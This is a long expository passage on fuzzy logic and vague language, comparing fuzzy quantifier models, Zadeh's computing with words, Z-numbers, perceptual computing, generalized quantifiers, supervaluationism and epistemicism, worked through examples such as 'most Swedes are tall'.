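| Swedish men | 169.4–189.4 cm (young Swiss men) | 0.60 | 0.33 |

For the same men, the degree of truth is 0.89, 0.33 or 0, depending only on whom we compare them with. The Swiss row uses a curve of the same width centred on 179.4 cm, the average height of Swiss men born between 1990 and 1997.

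The zero for Swedish men compared with Swedish men has a general explanation. If a curve gives someone of average height a grade of 0.5, and both the curve and the heights are symmetrical around the average, the grades above 0.5 balance those below it, and the proportion is exactly one half. In everyday speech, a person of average height is less than half tall, which would make the proportion smaller. So "most Swedes are tall" can hardly be true if "tall" means tall for a Swede. Anyone who asserts it must be comparing Swedes with an outside group, such as the people of other countries.

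Listeners usually work out the comparison class without trouble. Baldi, Fermüller and Hofer, in *On Fuzzification Mechanisms for Unary Quantification*, give the examples "many coins are heavy", "many cars are heavy" and "many planets are heavy", where the noun changes the standard for "heavy". They conclude that a method cannot be fully adequate if it computes the truth of such a sentence from fixed membership grades alone. In the Swedes problem, somebody has to choose the comparison class before the calculation starts, and that choice matters more than any later step.

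### Many slightly tall people

Sigma-counts are open to an objection even when everyone agrees on the curve. Ten people who are 167 cm in height each have a grade of 0.1. Their grades add up to 1, so the group counts as having one tall person, even though nobody in it is close to tall.

Zadeh saw the problem and suggested leaving out grades below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the ten people of 167 cm contribute nothing. In the original group of ten Swedes, the person of 168 cm drops out of the sigma-count, which falls from 7.2 to 7.05, and the sentence is true to degree 0.68 instead of 0.73.

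This remedy, however, brings back a small sharp boundary, because someone of 169 cm counts as a fifth of a tall person and someone a millimetre shorter doesn't count at all. It also doesn't remove the original difficulty, since ten people of 169 cm still add up to two tall people. Raising the threshold reduces that difficulty, but a threshold of 1 would count only people of at least 185 cm, which is a two-valued definition of "tall".

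### Rival ways of counting

Other researchers kept the membership grades but combined them differently. Some wanted to avoid the problem of low grades, and others objected that two very different populations can have the same sigma-count.

Ronald Yager's method, ordered weighted averaging, ranks people by their grade for "tall", highest first, and takes a weighted average of those grades. Each person's weight is the amount by which the grade of "most" rises when that person joins those ranked above. For ten people, the grade of "most" is 0 at a proportion of 0.5 and rises by a third at each of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so the sixth, seventh and eighth tallest each get a weight of one third and the others get none. Their grades for "tall" are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.5, which average 0.63. We get the same figure if we apply a single sharp cut-off for "tall" to everyone and average the grade of "most" over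 all cut-offs between 165 and 185 cm, treating each as equally likely.

Yager's method can give wrong results when the group is vague. Glöckner and Knoll, in *Fuzzy Quantifiers for Data Summarization and their Role in Granular Computing*, tested an extended version of it on weather images with the criterion "at least 60 percent of Southern Germany are cloudy". The method returned 0.1 for an image where the correct answer was 1, and 0.6 for another where the correct answer was 0. Clouds over other parts of Germany had affected the result.

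Glöckner and Knoll think it is a mistake to propose a formula without ensuring that it gives sensible results. They start with quantifiers on ordinary sets, where we can count members, and then look for a general procedure that extends any such quantifier to fuzzy sets. The procedure must satisfy six axioms. For instance, it must give the original result when applied to ordinary sets. "All X's are Y's" must be exactly as true as "it is not the case that some X's are not Y's". And "all men are tall" must never be truer than "all young men are tall", because it is the stronger claim.

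Several procedures pass, but they give different results for the ten Swedes. M_CX, which Glöckner and Knoll prefer on linguistic grounds, finds the group of people that best supports the sentence. Here that group is the seven tallest, who are all tall to at least degree 0.65, and seven out of ten is "most" to degree 0.67. The result is the lower of the two degrees, 0.65. Another procedure, M, sorts people into tall, not tall and undecided at every level of caution, and its result moves towards 0.5 when the undecided cases could change the outcome. It returns 0.55. A third, F_owa, extends Yager's method to harder cases and gives the same result here, 0.63.

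*The F^A Quantifier Fuzzification Mechanism* (Díaz-Hermida, Matabuena and Vidal, 2019) analyses the F^A model, which also satisfies the axioms. The model treats a person's grade as the share of voters who would call that person tall. Someone with a grade of 0.75 is counted as tall with probability 0.75, independently of everyone else. For every possible set of tall people, the model computes the degree to which that set is "most" of the group, then averages these degrees, weighted by the probability of each set. For the ten Swedes, the average is 0.70.

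| Method | "Most of the ten Swedes are tall" | "At least one of ten people of 167 cm is tall" |
|---|---|---|
| Sigma-count | 0.73 | 1 |
| F^A | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| M_CX | 0.65 | 0.1 |
| Yager, F_owa | 0.63 | 0.1 |
| M | 0.55 | 0.1 |

For ten people of 167 cm, Yager's method and Glöckner and Knoll's three procedures all give the sensible result that the sentence is no truer than "the tallest of them is tall". F^A does worse because it treats each person's slight chance of being called tall as independent of the others', so at least one of the ten will probably be called tall. But if voters agree on everybody's height, a voter who calls one person of 167 cm tall would presumably say the same of the other nine.

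Díaz-Hermida and colleagues prove that F^A converges to Zadeh's sigma-count model as the group grows, for much the same reason that the share of heads settles over many coin tosses. For all Swedish men born in 1990, F^A would thus agree closely with the sigma-count's 0.89. Yager's method does not converge in this way, and gives about 0.70. To answer doubts about whether the model is practical, Díaz-Hermida and colleagues also give exact algorithms for common quantifiers and an approximate method based on random sampling.

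### When both words are vague

We may also want to know what proportion of tall Swedes are rich, though "tall Swede" is less sharply defined than "Swede". Zadeh divides the sigma-count of people who are both tall and rich by the sigma-count of tall people, using the min rule for "and". This formula gives a strange result for the proportion of tall Swedes who are *not* tall. In our group of ten, the grades for "tall and not tall" add up to 1.8 and the grades for "tall" add up to 7.2, so the proportion is 1.8/7.2, or 0.25. The same formula gives 1 for the proportion of tall Swedes who are tall, so the two proportions add up to more than 1.

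The version of Zadeh's model to which F^A converges multiplies grades instead of taking the smaller one. The two shares then add up to 1, but the calculated share of tall Swedes who are tall is only 83 percent.

Baldi and colleagues describe a problem for any formula that works from grades alone. "Every child is a child" should be true even if there are borderline children, while "Every child is poor" should not be fully true if some of the children are only borderline poor. But "child" and "poor" might have the same grades for everyone in the group, and any such formula must then treat the two sentences alike. Baldi and colleagues don't reject such formulas, which may be good enough for searching a database, but they think a full account of the language would need a richer logic.

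They also question Glöckner's axioms, which led him to reject Łukasiewicz logic, one of the central systems of mathematical fuzzy logic, as a basis for quantifiers. They consider this rejection too hasty and propose a new family of procedures. *Implementierung und Vergleich von Quantoren-Fuzzifikationsmechanismen* (Okulmus, 2018) compares recent procedures against the axioms and provides a software tool for plotting their results.

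All of these models take the curve for "most" as given. In *Linguistic Quantifiers Modeled by Sugeno Integrals*, Ying defines "most" by raising the proportion to the power 3/2, so exactly half of a group counts as "most" to degree 0.35. With this curve, our sentence about the ten Swedes is true to degree 0.61 under the sigma-count instead of 0.73, a bigger change than switching from the sigma-count to M_CX. Ying admits that such definitions seem largely arbitrary, and calls the derivation of membership functions arguably the biggest open problem in fuzzy set theory. The law of large numbers justifies estimating a probability from repeated trials, but Ying knows of no comparable theorem for membership grades.

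## Computing with words: chained premises, "usually" and later systems

"Birds can fly" contains no quantifier, and few people would withdraw it on hearing about penguins. In 1984, Zadeh named such statements dispositions. He proposed that each is a quantified sentence from which the speaker has dropped a word such as "most" or "usually". "Birds can fly" is then short for "most birds can fly", and "snow is white" for "usually snow is white". (Default logic, which keeps two-valued truth, instead treats "birds can fly" as a rule that applies unless there is a known exception.)

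The sigma-count can then give a degree of truth for "snow is white", read as "usually, snow is white". For example, five samples of snow that are white to degrees 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 have an average of 0.68. If "usually" has the same curve as "most", rising from 0 at 0.5 to 1 at 0.8, then "snow is white" is true of these samples to degree 0.6.

Restoring the word takes judgment, though. Zadeh's example is "young men like young women", which could mean that most young men like *most* young women, or that they like *mostly* young women. Suppose there are 100 young women. A man who likes ten women, all of them young, likes mostly young women, but he likes only 10 percent of the young women. A man who likes 90 of the young women and 300 older ones likes most young women, but only 23 percent of the women he likes are young. Zadeh thought the "mostly" reading more likely. His theory can represent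 either reading, but it has no rule for choosing between them.

### Most of most

Dispositions are useful in reasoning if we can combine them. From "most students are undergraduates" and "most undergraduates are young", Zadeh infers that at least "most times most" students are young. Suppose 800 of 1,000 students are undergraduates and 640 of those 800 are young. Then at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the students are young. The share could be as high as 0.84, because the 200 graduate students might all be young too.

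We use the extension principle to multiply "most" by itself as a fuzzy set. For each possible share of young students, we look for two proportions whose product is that share and that both fit "most" as well as possible. These two proportions are always equal.

| Share of students who are young | Best pair | Grade in "most times most" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.36 | 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.33 |
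| 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.7 | 0.67 |
| 0.64 | 0.8 × 0.8 | 1 |

So the curve rises from 0 at 0.25 to 1 at 0.64, and the conclusion is much weaker than "most students are young". A share just under one half still fits it to degree 0.67. Longer chains weaken the conclusion further. With four premises containing "most", a share of only 0.41 fits it perfectly. This weakening is correct because proportions can shrink in this way, whereas a chain of "all" premises doesn't weaken the conclusion.

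The rule works only if everyone in the middle group also belongs to the first group, as every undergraduate is a student. Suppose a country has 100 jockeys, 90 of them men, and 90 percent of its four million men are over 170 cm. Most jockeys are men and most men are over 170 cm, so applying the rule here would imply that at least 81 percent of jockeys are over 170 cm. But there might be no jockeys over 170 cm, because 90 short men barely change the percentage for four million.

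Zadeh's more general rule avoids the problem by changing the second premise to "most jockeys *who are men* are over 170 cm". The rule is then the ordinary multiplication rule of probability, applied to proportions that we know only as "most". A defender of standard probability has no reason to reject the inference, and could object only to describing "most" with a membership curve.

The same holds for Zadeh's rule for joining two dispositions. If 80 of 100 students are young and 80 are single, then at least 60 and at most 80 are both. These limits can be found by counting.

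Denying a disposition is less simple. If exactly half of all birds are flightless, then on the standard curve "it is not the case that most birds can fly" is fully true, while "most birds cannot fly" is true to degree 0. Zadeh infers "birds cannot fly" from the denial only if "most" means roughly "at least half".

### Sentences as constraints

These rules cover a handful of sentence patterns, but Zadeh wanted a method for ordinary language in general. After his 1972 presentation on using words as the values of variables, the control theorist Rudolf Kalman had asked whether Zadeh was offering important ideas or "indulging in wishful thinking".

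In computing with words, the meaning of a sentence is a constraint on some variable, which the sentence may not mention. "Carol lives in a small city near San Francisco" constrains Carol's place of residence to the fuzzy set of cities that are both small and near San Francisco. Zadeh writes the general form as "X isr R", where X is the variable, R is the constraint, and the letter r stands for the way in which R constrains X. His list of types includes these:

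| Type | Example | What R gives |
|---|---|---|
| Possibilistic | Mary is young | How possible each age is for Mary |
| Veristic | John is proficient in English, French and German | How true it is of each language (1, 0.7 and 0.6) |
| Probabilistic | X follows a bell curve | How probable each value is |
| Usuality | Usually X is small | A fuzzy set that X belongs to with the probability "usually" |
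| Fuzzy graph | If X is small then Y is large | A rough outline of a function |

Zadeh combines constraints according to their type, taking the intersection of two possibilistic constraints and the union of two veristic ones. Intersection suits Mary's age because she has only one, so learning that she is young and that she is not very young narrows the possibilities. Union suits the languages John speaks because he can speak several, and learning that he speaks English and that he speaks French adds to the list.

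After translating the sentences into constraints, we calculate with them and translate the result back into words. From "Carol lives near Mary" and "Mary lives near Pat", Zadeh concludes that Carol lives not far from Pat. Suppose the grade of "near" is 1 up to 2 km and falls linearly to 0 at 5 km. Then the possibility that Carol and Pat live a given distance apart is 1 up to 4 km and falls to 0 at 10 km. Whoever sets up the calculation has to supply the geometrical fact that the direct route from Carol to Pat is no longer than the route through Mary, because neither sentence contains it.

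Generalized constraints also provide the translation step that Zadeh's perception-based probability theory needed. In Zadeh's example, "Usually Robert returns from work at about 6 pm" becomes the statement that the fuzzy event of Robert returning at about 6 pm has the fuzzy probability "usually".

A granular distribution is known only in clumps, for example "if X is small then its probability is small, if X is medium then its probability is large, and if X is large then its probability is small". Zadeh multiplies two such descriptions to get a joint distribution in words. He assumes that the underlying probabilities add up to 1, which the usual rules of fuzzy arithmetic don't ensure.

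Piegat and Pluciński (2015), in *Computing with Words with the Use of Inverse RDM Models*, trace the trouble to interval arithmetic. Subtracting the interval from 1 to 3 from the interval from 3 to 4 gives 0 to 3, but adding 1 to 3 back gives 1 to 6 rather than the original 3 to 4, because the arithmetic doesn't keep track of how the quantities are related. If "most" covers shares from 0.5 to 1 and its opposite covers shares from 0 to 0.5, adding them as unrelated intervals gives a total between 0.5 and 1.5, although the two shares always add up to 1. Piegat and Pluciński add a variable that marks a position within the interval, so that one share falls as the other rises.

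### Z-numbers

*Generalized Theory of Uncertainty* (Zadeh, 2011) distinguished probabilistic from possibilistic uncertainty and held that they also occur in combination. One combination is the Z-number, which *A Note on Z-numbers* (Zadeh, 2011) introduced to represent how reliable a piece of information is. A Z-number is a pair (A, B), where A restricts the values of a variable and B measures how certain that restriction is. Zadeh's example is "about 45 min, very sure".

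To calculate with this pair, we need two curves. Suppose that "about 45 minutes" has grade 1 at 45 minutes and falls in a straight line to 0 at 35 and 55 minutes. Suppose also that "very sure" rises from 0 at a probability of 0.7 to 1 at 0.9. We don't know the probability distribution of driving times, but we can test how well any candidate fits. As with the tall Swede picked at random, the probability of "about 45 minutes" is the average of the grades, weighted by the probability the candidate gives each driving time.

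| Driving times | Probability of "about 45 minutes" | Grade of "very sure" |
|---|---|---|
| 45 min (probability 0.9), 120 min (0.1) | 0.9 | 1 |
| 45 min (0.8), 50 min (0.1), 60 min (0.1) | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Always 50 min | 0.5 | 0 |

A road on which every tenth drive takes two hours fits the Z-number perfectly, while a road that always takes 50 minutes doesn't fit it at all. This ranking seems backwards for someone who has to catch a plane. It arises because the calculation uses a single number for both how well a time fits the words and how often it occurs. If the curve for "about 45 minutes" had a flat top from 40 to 50 minutes, the second road would fit too, so the result depends heavily on a choice that the speaker never made.

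The extension principle also gives the average driving time. If every drive takes between 20 and 120 minutes, averages from 42.5 to 52.5 minutes have possibility 1, and the possibility falls to 0 at 37.5 and 67.5 minutes. If the longest possible drive is 240 minutes instead, the highest average with possibility 1 rises from 52.5 to 64.5 minutes. The assumed longest drive therefore has a large effect on the answer, as the shortest allowed height does in the Swedes problem.

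It is also somewhat unclear what the second part of a Z-number measures. Banerjee (2021), in *Decade of the Z-Numbers*, describes it as the reliability or certainty of the statement, but in the calculation it is the probability that a drive takes about 45 minutes. A driver who has timed hundreds of trips can be very sure that only 70 percent of them take about 45 minutes. "Usually" seems a more natural second part than "very sure". Aliev (2017) calls values qualified by "usually" U-numbers.

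Adding two Z-numbers, say for two legs of a journey, means searching over pairs of unknown distributions. Zadeh remarked that problems of computing with Z-numbers are easy to formulate but difficult to solve, according to *An Outline of New Approach to Computation with Z-Numbers* (2026), which bases the computation on lower previsions instead. A lower prevision is roughly the lowest expected value that the available information allows. If we read "very sure" as "with probability at least 0.9", the lower prevision of the driving time above is 42.5 minutes.

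### Perceptual computing

Zadeh usually chose his curves himself. Jerry Mendel, an electrical engineer at the University of Southern California, wanted them to come from the people who use the words. He argued that a single curve is not enough because words mean different things to different people. An interval type-2 fuzzy set allows for this variation by giving each object a range of grades instead of one.

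In *Advances in linguistic data-oriented uncertainty modeling, reasoning, and intelligent decision making*, a dissertation that Mendel supervised, Rajati (2015) built such sets from the answers of 48 people recruited online. For "tall", a person of 180 cm has a grade between 0 and about 0.54, and a person of 189 cm has a grade between about 0.44 and 1. These ranges represent disagreement more accurately than a single line would. But they also have exact edges, so the worry about false precision now applies to those edges.

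In Mendel's perceptual computer, an encoder turns words into fuzzy sets, an engine calculates with them, and a decoder picks the word in a fixed vocabulary whose fuzzy set best matches the result. The decoder measures the match by dividing the area the two sets' curves share by the total area they cover.

### Published answers to Zadeh's problems

For the Swedes problem, which Zadeh left unsolved, Rajati got an average height of 187.96 cm with ordinary fuzzy sets and about 186.2 cm with type-2 sets. In words, the answer was that the average height is "tall".

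The method averages "tall", weighted by "most", and "not tall", weighted by "few". Rajati's curve for "tall" has grade 1 from 185 to 193 cm and falls to 0 at about 204 cm, where "very tall" applies instead. Someone of 210 cm therefore counts as not tall, contrary to ordinary English usage. If 80 percent of Swedes are between 185 and 193 cm and the other 20 percent can be any height from 140 to 220 cm, the average could be anything from 176 to about 198 cm.

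Rajati gets a single figure by taking the centre of gravity of the resulting curve, but this is a convention and doesn't follow from the premise. In Zadeh's own formulation, the possibility curve rises from 0 at 167.5 cm to 1 at 178 cm and then stays flat. Its centre of gravity is 186.2 cm if the tallest allowed height is 200 cm, and 196.3 cm if it is 220 cm. The result rises by about 10 cm, although the possibility that a few people are 220 cm tall is not evidence about the average Swede's height.

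Another of Zadeh's problems adds that most tall Swedes are blond, and asks how probable it is that Magnus, a Swede picked at random, is blond. Zadeh's answer is "most times most", which Rajati's decoder translates as "probable". Rajati objects that this ignores blond Swedes who are not tall. If "most" is 0.8, the probability is 0.64 if none of the Swedes who are not tall are blond, and 0.84 if all of those Swedes are. With type-2 sets, Rajati puts the lower and upper probabilities at around 80 and 87 percent, or "very probable". I think Rajati's objection is right, at least if Zadeh's answer is meant as the probability itself and not a lower limit.

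Solving the problem "Probably John is tall. What is the probability that John is short?" requires a search over probability distributions. *On Advanced Computing With Words Using the Generalized Extension Principle* (Rajati and Mendel, 2014) gives a numerical method for such problems. As Rajati's dissertation describes it, the program tries 10,000 bell curves for John's height. For each curve, it calculates the probability that he is tall, the degree to which that probability counts as "probable", and the probability that he is short. It then keeps the highest degree found for each probability that he is short. The resulting answer is that it is extremely improbable that John is short.

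Replacing "short" with other words gives less stable results. The answers below come from the same survey, with its type-2 sets reduced to ordinary ones in two different ways.

| John is … | Using the upper edge of each range | Using a curve inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| medium | very improbable | extremely improbable |
| moderately tall | probable | toss-up |
| tall | probable | probable |
| very tall | improbable | extremely improbable |

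The row for "tall" is a check on the method, because the premise already contains the answer. Rajati reports that some combinations of curves and distributions fail it.

Piegat and Pluciński address a problem they believed nobody had solved: if "usually most" United Airlines flights from San Francisco are on time, how probable is a delay? If "usually" means 80 percent of days, "most" means 80 percent of flights, and every day has the same number of flights, then at least 64 percent of flights leave on time, and the probability of a delay is at most 0.36. Piegat and Pluciński use curves instead of fixed percentages. Their curve for "usually" starts to rise at one third, so something that happens on 40 percent of days counts as usual to degree 0.2. Few passengers would accept that usage. Piegat and Pluciński say that solved problems of this kind are rare, and they doubt that engineers, economists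 or physicians could easily apply the existing methods.

### Formal quantifiers and summaries of data

The Czech mathematician Vilém Novák defines "almost all", "most" and "many" as intermediate quantifiers, between "all" and "some", and uses a formal fuzzy logic to prove which syllogisms containing them are valid. For example, "Most students are undergraduates, and all undergraduates have a library card, so most students have a library card" is valid however we draw the curve for "most". Multiplying "most" by "most" gives a conclusion where no such syllogism is available, but that conclusion depends on the curve.

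Linguistic summaries avoid most of the difficulties above because they start from data, so there are no unknown populations to search through. A program that has everybody's height can compute how true "most are tall" is, do the same for other candidate sentences, and print the best one. Rajati considers summarization the most secure of Zadeh's reasons for computing with words, since even experts have to report results to others in ordinary language.

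### Cost, curves and translation by hand

Zadeh admitted in 1999 that the effort of solving his optimization problems "may be excessive in relation to the imprecision" of the words. Rajati's search supports this concern. It has to assume a shape for the distribution, and it gets slower with every additional parameter. A similar problem about a product's reliability took 250,000 distributions, and the result was a phrase such as "somewhat improbable".

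Outside Mendel's group, little empirical evidence supports the curves. Zadeh squares the grades of "tall" to get "very tall", so that 0.5 becomes 0.25, but warns that this is a convention and not a realistic account of "very". According to a 2018 interview in IEEE Systems, Man and Cybernetics Magazine, the experimental science of word use that computing with words requires did not yet exist. Building one would mean studying how people use quantifiers, hedges and connectives, for instance on the internet.

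Rajati also questions whether the test problems need solving. Anyone can look up the average height of Swedes online, and a builder deciding how high to make a doorway cannot use the answer "tall". Rajati still sees a need for words where there is little to measure, as with the quality of an article submitted to a journal, or where data are hard to get, as with events in a closed country.

In all of this work, people turned the sentences into mathematics. In one step of Rajati's general recipe, the solver decides which quantity each word constrains, which Rajati concedes can be difficult. "Most" in "most Swedes are tall" constrains a proportion of people, and "probably" in "probably John is tall" constrains a probability, but neither sentence mentions the quantity. Language models can now attempt this step, but the published solutions begin after a person has done it.

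## The reply that two-valued logic can be kept

A logician can translate "most adult Swedes are tall" without using degrees of truth. Zadeh's criticism of two-valued logic applies to the system that introductory courses teach, whose only quantifiers are "all" and "some". But two-valued logic requires only that every statement be true or false. We can still add quantifiers such as "most", admit that we don't know where "tall" begins, and treat "usually" as a rule for drawing conclusions that we may have to withdraw.

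### "Most" as a relation between two groups

First-order logic, the standard introductory system, has one quantifier for "everything" and one for "something". It expresses "All children are asleep" as "for everything, if it is a child, then it is asleep". "Most" cannot be treated the same way by adding a quantifier for "most things", as Zimmermann (2007) shows in *Barwise & Cooper (1981). Generalized Quantifiers and Natural Language*. Suppose there are five adults, all awake, and five children. If four of the children are asleep, then most children are asleep, but "most things are sleeping children" is false because only four of the ten people are sleeping children. If only one child is asleep, then most children are awake, but "for most things, if it is a child, then it is asleep" is true because it holds for six of the ten people, trivially for the five adults and also for the sleeping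 child.

Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper solved this problem in 1981, four years before Zadeh's first attack on probability. They treated "most" as a relation between two groups, which logicians call a generalized quantifier. On their definition, "most A are B" is true if more As are B than are not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005), Gottlob Frege, the inventor of modern logic, already understood quantifiers this way in the 1870s. The definition is two-valued. If "tall" means at least 180 cm, six of the ten Swedes in the worked example are tall, so "most of them are tall" is true.

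First-order logic cannot define this relation. If we know the size of the group, we can write a substitute, such as "there are six different Swedes who are all tall" for a group of ten Swedes. For 20 Swedes we need another sentence, with 11 in place of six. No single sentence works for groups of every size, because the number of quantifiers nested inside one another limits how large a number a first-order sentence can express. For example, a definition with 50 nested quantifiers cannot distinguish a group of 50 tall people and 51 others from a group of 51 tall people and 50 others, yet most people are tall only in the second group. With more quantifiers, the same problem occurs in larger groups.

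Westerståhl's *Quantifiers* reports a stronger result by Phokion Kolaitis and Jouko Väänänen. We cannot define "most" even if we add to textbook logic any finite number of quantifiers that describe a single set, such as "most things". The same is true of "at least two thirds" and other proportions. Zadeh was therefore right that textbook logic cannot express "most", but linguists and logicians already knew this and had developed a richer two-valued logic that could.

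Westerståhl notes that adding "most" to first-order logic destroys two of its properties, completeness and compactness. Completeness means that a formal proof system can derive every valid sentence. Compactness means that if every finite selection from a list of sentences can be true together, so can the whole list. Fuzzy logic can also lack completeness. Bruno Scarpellini proved in 1962 that first-order Łukasiewicz logic, one of the main fuzzy systems, has no complete proof system.

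In return, we get inferences that don't depend on a membership curve. If most adult Swedes are tall and at least half of adult Swedes are women, then some adult Swedish woman is tall, because two groups that large must overlap. Westerståhl, in *Generalized Quantifiers*, gives the same pattern with "more than 90 percent" and "at least 10 percent". The definition also gives a lower limit for Zadeh's chain about students. If more than half of students are undergraduates and more than half of undergraduates are young, then more than a quarter of students are young. Zadeh's curve for "most times most" also starts to rise at exactly 0.25. Fuzzy logic adds a ranking of the shares above a quarter.

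Generalized quantifiers also gave linguists a test for theories of such words. "Most students smoke" means the same as "most students are students who smoke", and every determiner (a word such as "most", "all" or "no" that combines with a noun) seems to allow this rewording. This property is called conservativity. The two-valued definition of "most" has it, as does Zadeh's formula with the min rule, but not the version that multiplies grades. Take a group consisting of one person who is tall to degree 0.5 and rich to degree 1. When grades are multiplied, the share of tall people who are rich is (0.5 × 1)/0.5, or 1. But the person is *tall and rich* to degree 0.5, so the share of tall people who are tall and rich is (0.5 × 0.5)/0.5, or 0.5.

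Defenders of fuzzy logic reply that "more than half" is too sharp. If 51 of 100 Swedes are tall, the definition makes "most are tall" true, but if one of them were slightly shorter, it would be false. On the standard curve, such a bare majority hardly counts as "most". But a generalized quantifier can use another threshold, such as 60 percent, or let the context set it. Barwise and Cooper, as Zimmermann summarizes them, let the meanings of "most", "many" and "few" vary with context. If 20 Swedes have won a Nobel Prize and 20 live in Berlin, for example, "many Swedes have won the Nobel Prize" is true and "many Swedes live in Berlin" is false. This removes the arbitrary choice of one half, but there is still a sharp boundary in any given context, so "most" raises the same difficulty as "tall".

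### "Tall" with many cut-offs

In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine (1975) treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. He invents a predicate "nice" that applies to numbers above 15 and does not apply to numbers below 13. These rules leave 14 undecided, and we could settle it either way without contradicting them. Similarly, our use of "tall" settles that someone of 190 cm is tall and someone of 160 cm is not, but we are free to draw the line at various heights in between.

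Under Fine's theory, supervaluationism, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable cut-off, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Here the acceptable cut-offs are the heights above 165 cm and up to 185 cm, to match the standard curve, and "most" means more than half. The results for the ten Swedes are below, with the fuzzy degrees for comparison.

| Sentence | True on which cut-offs | Supervaluationism | Fuzzy degree |
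|---|---|---|---|
| The person of 188 cm is tall | All | True | 1 |
| The person of 178 cm is tall | Up to 178 cm | Neither | 0.65 |
| The person of 178 cm is tall or not tall | All | True | 0.65 |
| Most of the ten are tall | Up to 180 cm | Neither | 0.73 |

The third row shows the theory's main attraction. Wherever we draw the line, the person of 178 cm is on one side of it, so "tall or not tall" is true although neither half is true on its own. The same holds for every other law of classical logic, and for sentences that are true because of how "tall" works, such as "if the person of 178 cm is tall, so is the person of 180 cm". *Fine (1975): Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, a formalization for the proof checker Lean, uses height-like cut-offs in this way and proves that such comparisons hold. Fine used related examples to argue against theories in which a sentence's degree of truth depends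 only on the degrees of truth of its parts.

Supervaluationism also deals with the sorites series from 185 cm down to 165 cm. On each cut-off, exactly one conditional in the chain is false, the one that crosses it. So it is false that all the conditionals are true, and we can't conclude that a person of 165 cm is tall. But no particular conditional is false, because each one is true on nearly every cut-off. This explains why we can't find the faulty step. Awkwardly, "some person is tall and another, one millimetre shorter, is not" counts as true because it is true on every cut-off, even though no pair of people makes it true.

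Fine argues that his account is the only one that meets four conditions. A completely precise language must obey classical logic. Making words more precise must never change the truth value of a sentence that is already true or false. It must always be possible to make the language completely precise. Finally, we must be able to settle any undecided sentence as true or as false. Someone who believes in degrees of truth would probably reject the last condition, since on that view a sentence that is true to degree 0.65 already has a truth value and doesn't need to be settled.

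The method also works for "most", because Fine allows quantifiers to be vague, so it answers the complaint that the two-valued definition ignores this vagueness. If the line for "most" can lie anywhere above 0.5 and up to 0.8, then "most are tall" is neither true nor false of a group in which 51 of 100 are clearly tall. For the ten Swedes, the sentence is true with any cut-off for "tall" up to 175 cm, wherever the line for "most" lies, because at least eight of them are then tall. It is false with any cut-off above 180 cm. Between 175 and 180 cm, the result depends on both the cut-off for "tall" and the line for "most".

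Supervaluationism keeps the laws of classical logic but gives up bivalence, since it treats "the person of 178 cm is tall" as neither true nor false. Fine himself has since moved to a different approach. In *The possibility of vagueness*, Fine (2015) proposes that vagueness belongs to a whole range of cases instead of a single one, and he uses a logic weaker than classical logic.

### "Tall" with one unknown cut-off

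Epistemicism, whose best-known defender is Timothy Williamson, also keeps bivalence. Wright (1995) describes it in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* as the view that every sorites series has a last case to which the word applies, and that speakers hesitate only because they don't know where it is. If "tall" begins at 179.3 cm, six of the ten Swedes are tall and "most of them are tall" is true. If it begins at 180.5 cm, only five are tall and the sentence is false. On this view, one of these verdicts is right, but we couldn't find out which by measuring the ten people again.

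Williamson supports bivalence by arguing that nobody can coherently deny it. Suppose that "Anna is tall" is neither true nor false. The sentence is true exactly when Anna is tall, and false exactly when she is not. So Anna is not tall and not *not* tall, which is a contradiction. A supervaluationist has to deny that "Anna is tall" is true whenever Anna is tall. A fuzzy logician can accept the reasoning but deny that its result is absurd. If Anna is tall to degree 0.75, then "Anna is not tall and not *not* tall" is true to degree 0.25.

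Dorr (2005) explains in *Williamson on Epistemicism* that if "he is thin" is either true or false of a borderline man, and we know neither that he is thin nor that he is not, then there is something we don't know. Williamson explains this ignorance by saying that knowledge needs a margin for error. Suppose again that "tall" begins at 179.3 cm. If people had used the word a little differently, it would have begun at 179.4 cm, and nobody would have noticed. Anyone who now believes that it begins at 179.3 cm is right only by luck, so their belief isn't knowledge.

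This argument explains why we couldn't find the line if there were one, but not what determines where it falls. *Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order* describes Williamson as holding that our use of a word fixes its one correct sharp interpretation. But it is hard to see what in our use of "tall" could favour 179.3 cm over 179.4 cm. Epistemicists accept this difficulty because the alternatives require changing logic or the notion of truth.

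### Cut-offs and the average height

Both theories give an answer to Zadeh's problem about the average height of Swedes. Suppose again that nobody is under 150 cm. If "tall" means at least *c* cm and more than half of Swedes are tall, the average is above (150 + *c*)/2 cm. With a cut-off of 180 cm, for example, it is above 165 cm.

A supervaluationist who accepts "most Swedes are tall" as true must accept it on every cut-off, including 185 cm. The average is therefore above 167.5 cm, which is where the possibility curve in the fuzzy solution starts to rise. The two results agree because the lowest averages come from populations in which everyone is either 150 or 185 cm, and nobody is a borderline case. An epistemicist knows only that the sentence is true on the actual cut-off, which might be barely above 165 cm, so she can be sure only that the average is above 157.5 cm.

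These answers are at least as cautious as the fuzzy one, use no grades, and give no best estimate. The supervaluationist's answer also depends on a very demanding premise. By the height figures given earlier, only about 31 percent of Swedish men born in 1990 are at least 185 cm, so "Most Swedish men are tall" is not true on every cut-off, although the fuzzy method makes it true to degree 0.89. A supervaluationist could reply that a speaker has a narrower range of cut-offs in mind, but would then need to explain how listeners work out that range.

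### Whether cut-offs can replace degrees

The main objection from fuzzy logic to supervaluationism is that it treats all borderline cases alike. People of 168 cm and 184 cm are both "neither tall nor not tall", though the second is much closer to being tall. The supervaluationist can rank them, because every cut-off that makes the shorter person tall also makes the taller one tall. But a ranking doesn't show how much closer to tall one person is than another, and it doesn't help us compare different words. We can't use it to tell whether Anna is more clearly tall than she is rich, because the cut-offs for height and wealth have no common scale.

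We could add a scale by measuring the share of cut-offs that make a sentence true. "Most of the ten are tall" is true for cut-offs in 15 of the 20 centimetres, so it gets 0.75. "The person of 178 cm is tall" gets 0.65, the same as its fuzzy degree, and "tall or not tall" still gets 1. But this scale requires the extra assumption that every centimetre counts equally, and its numbers behave like probabilities, not like Zadeh's grades.

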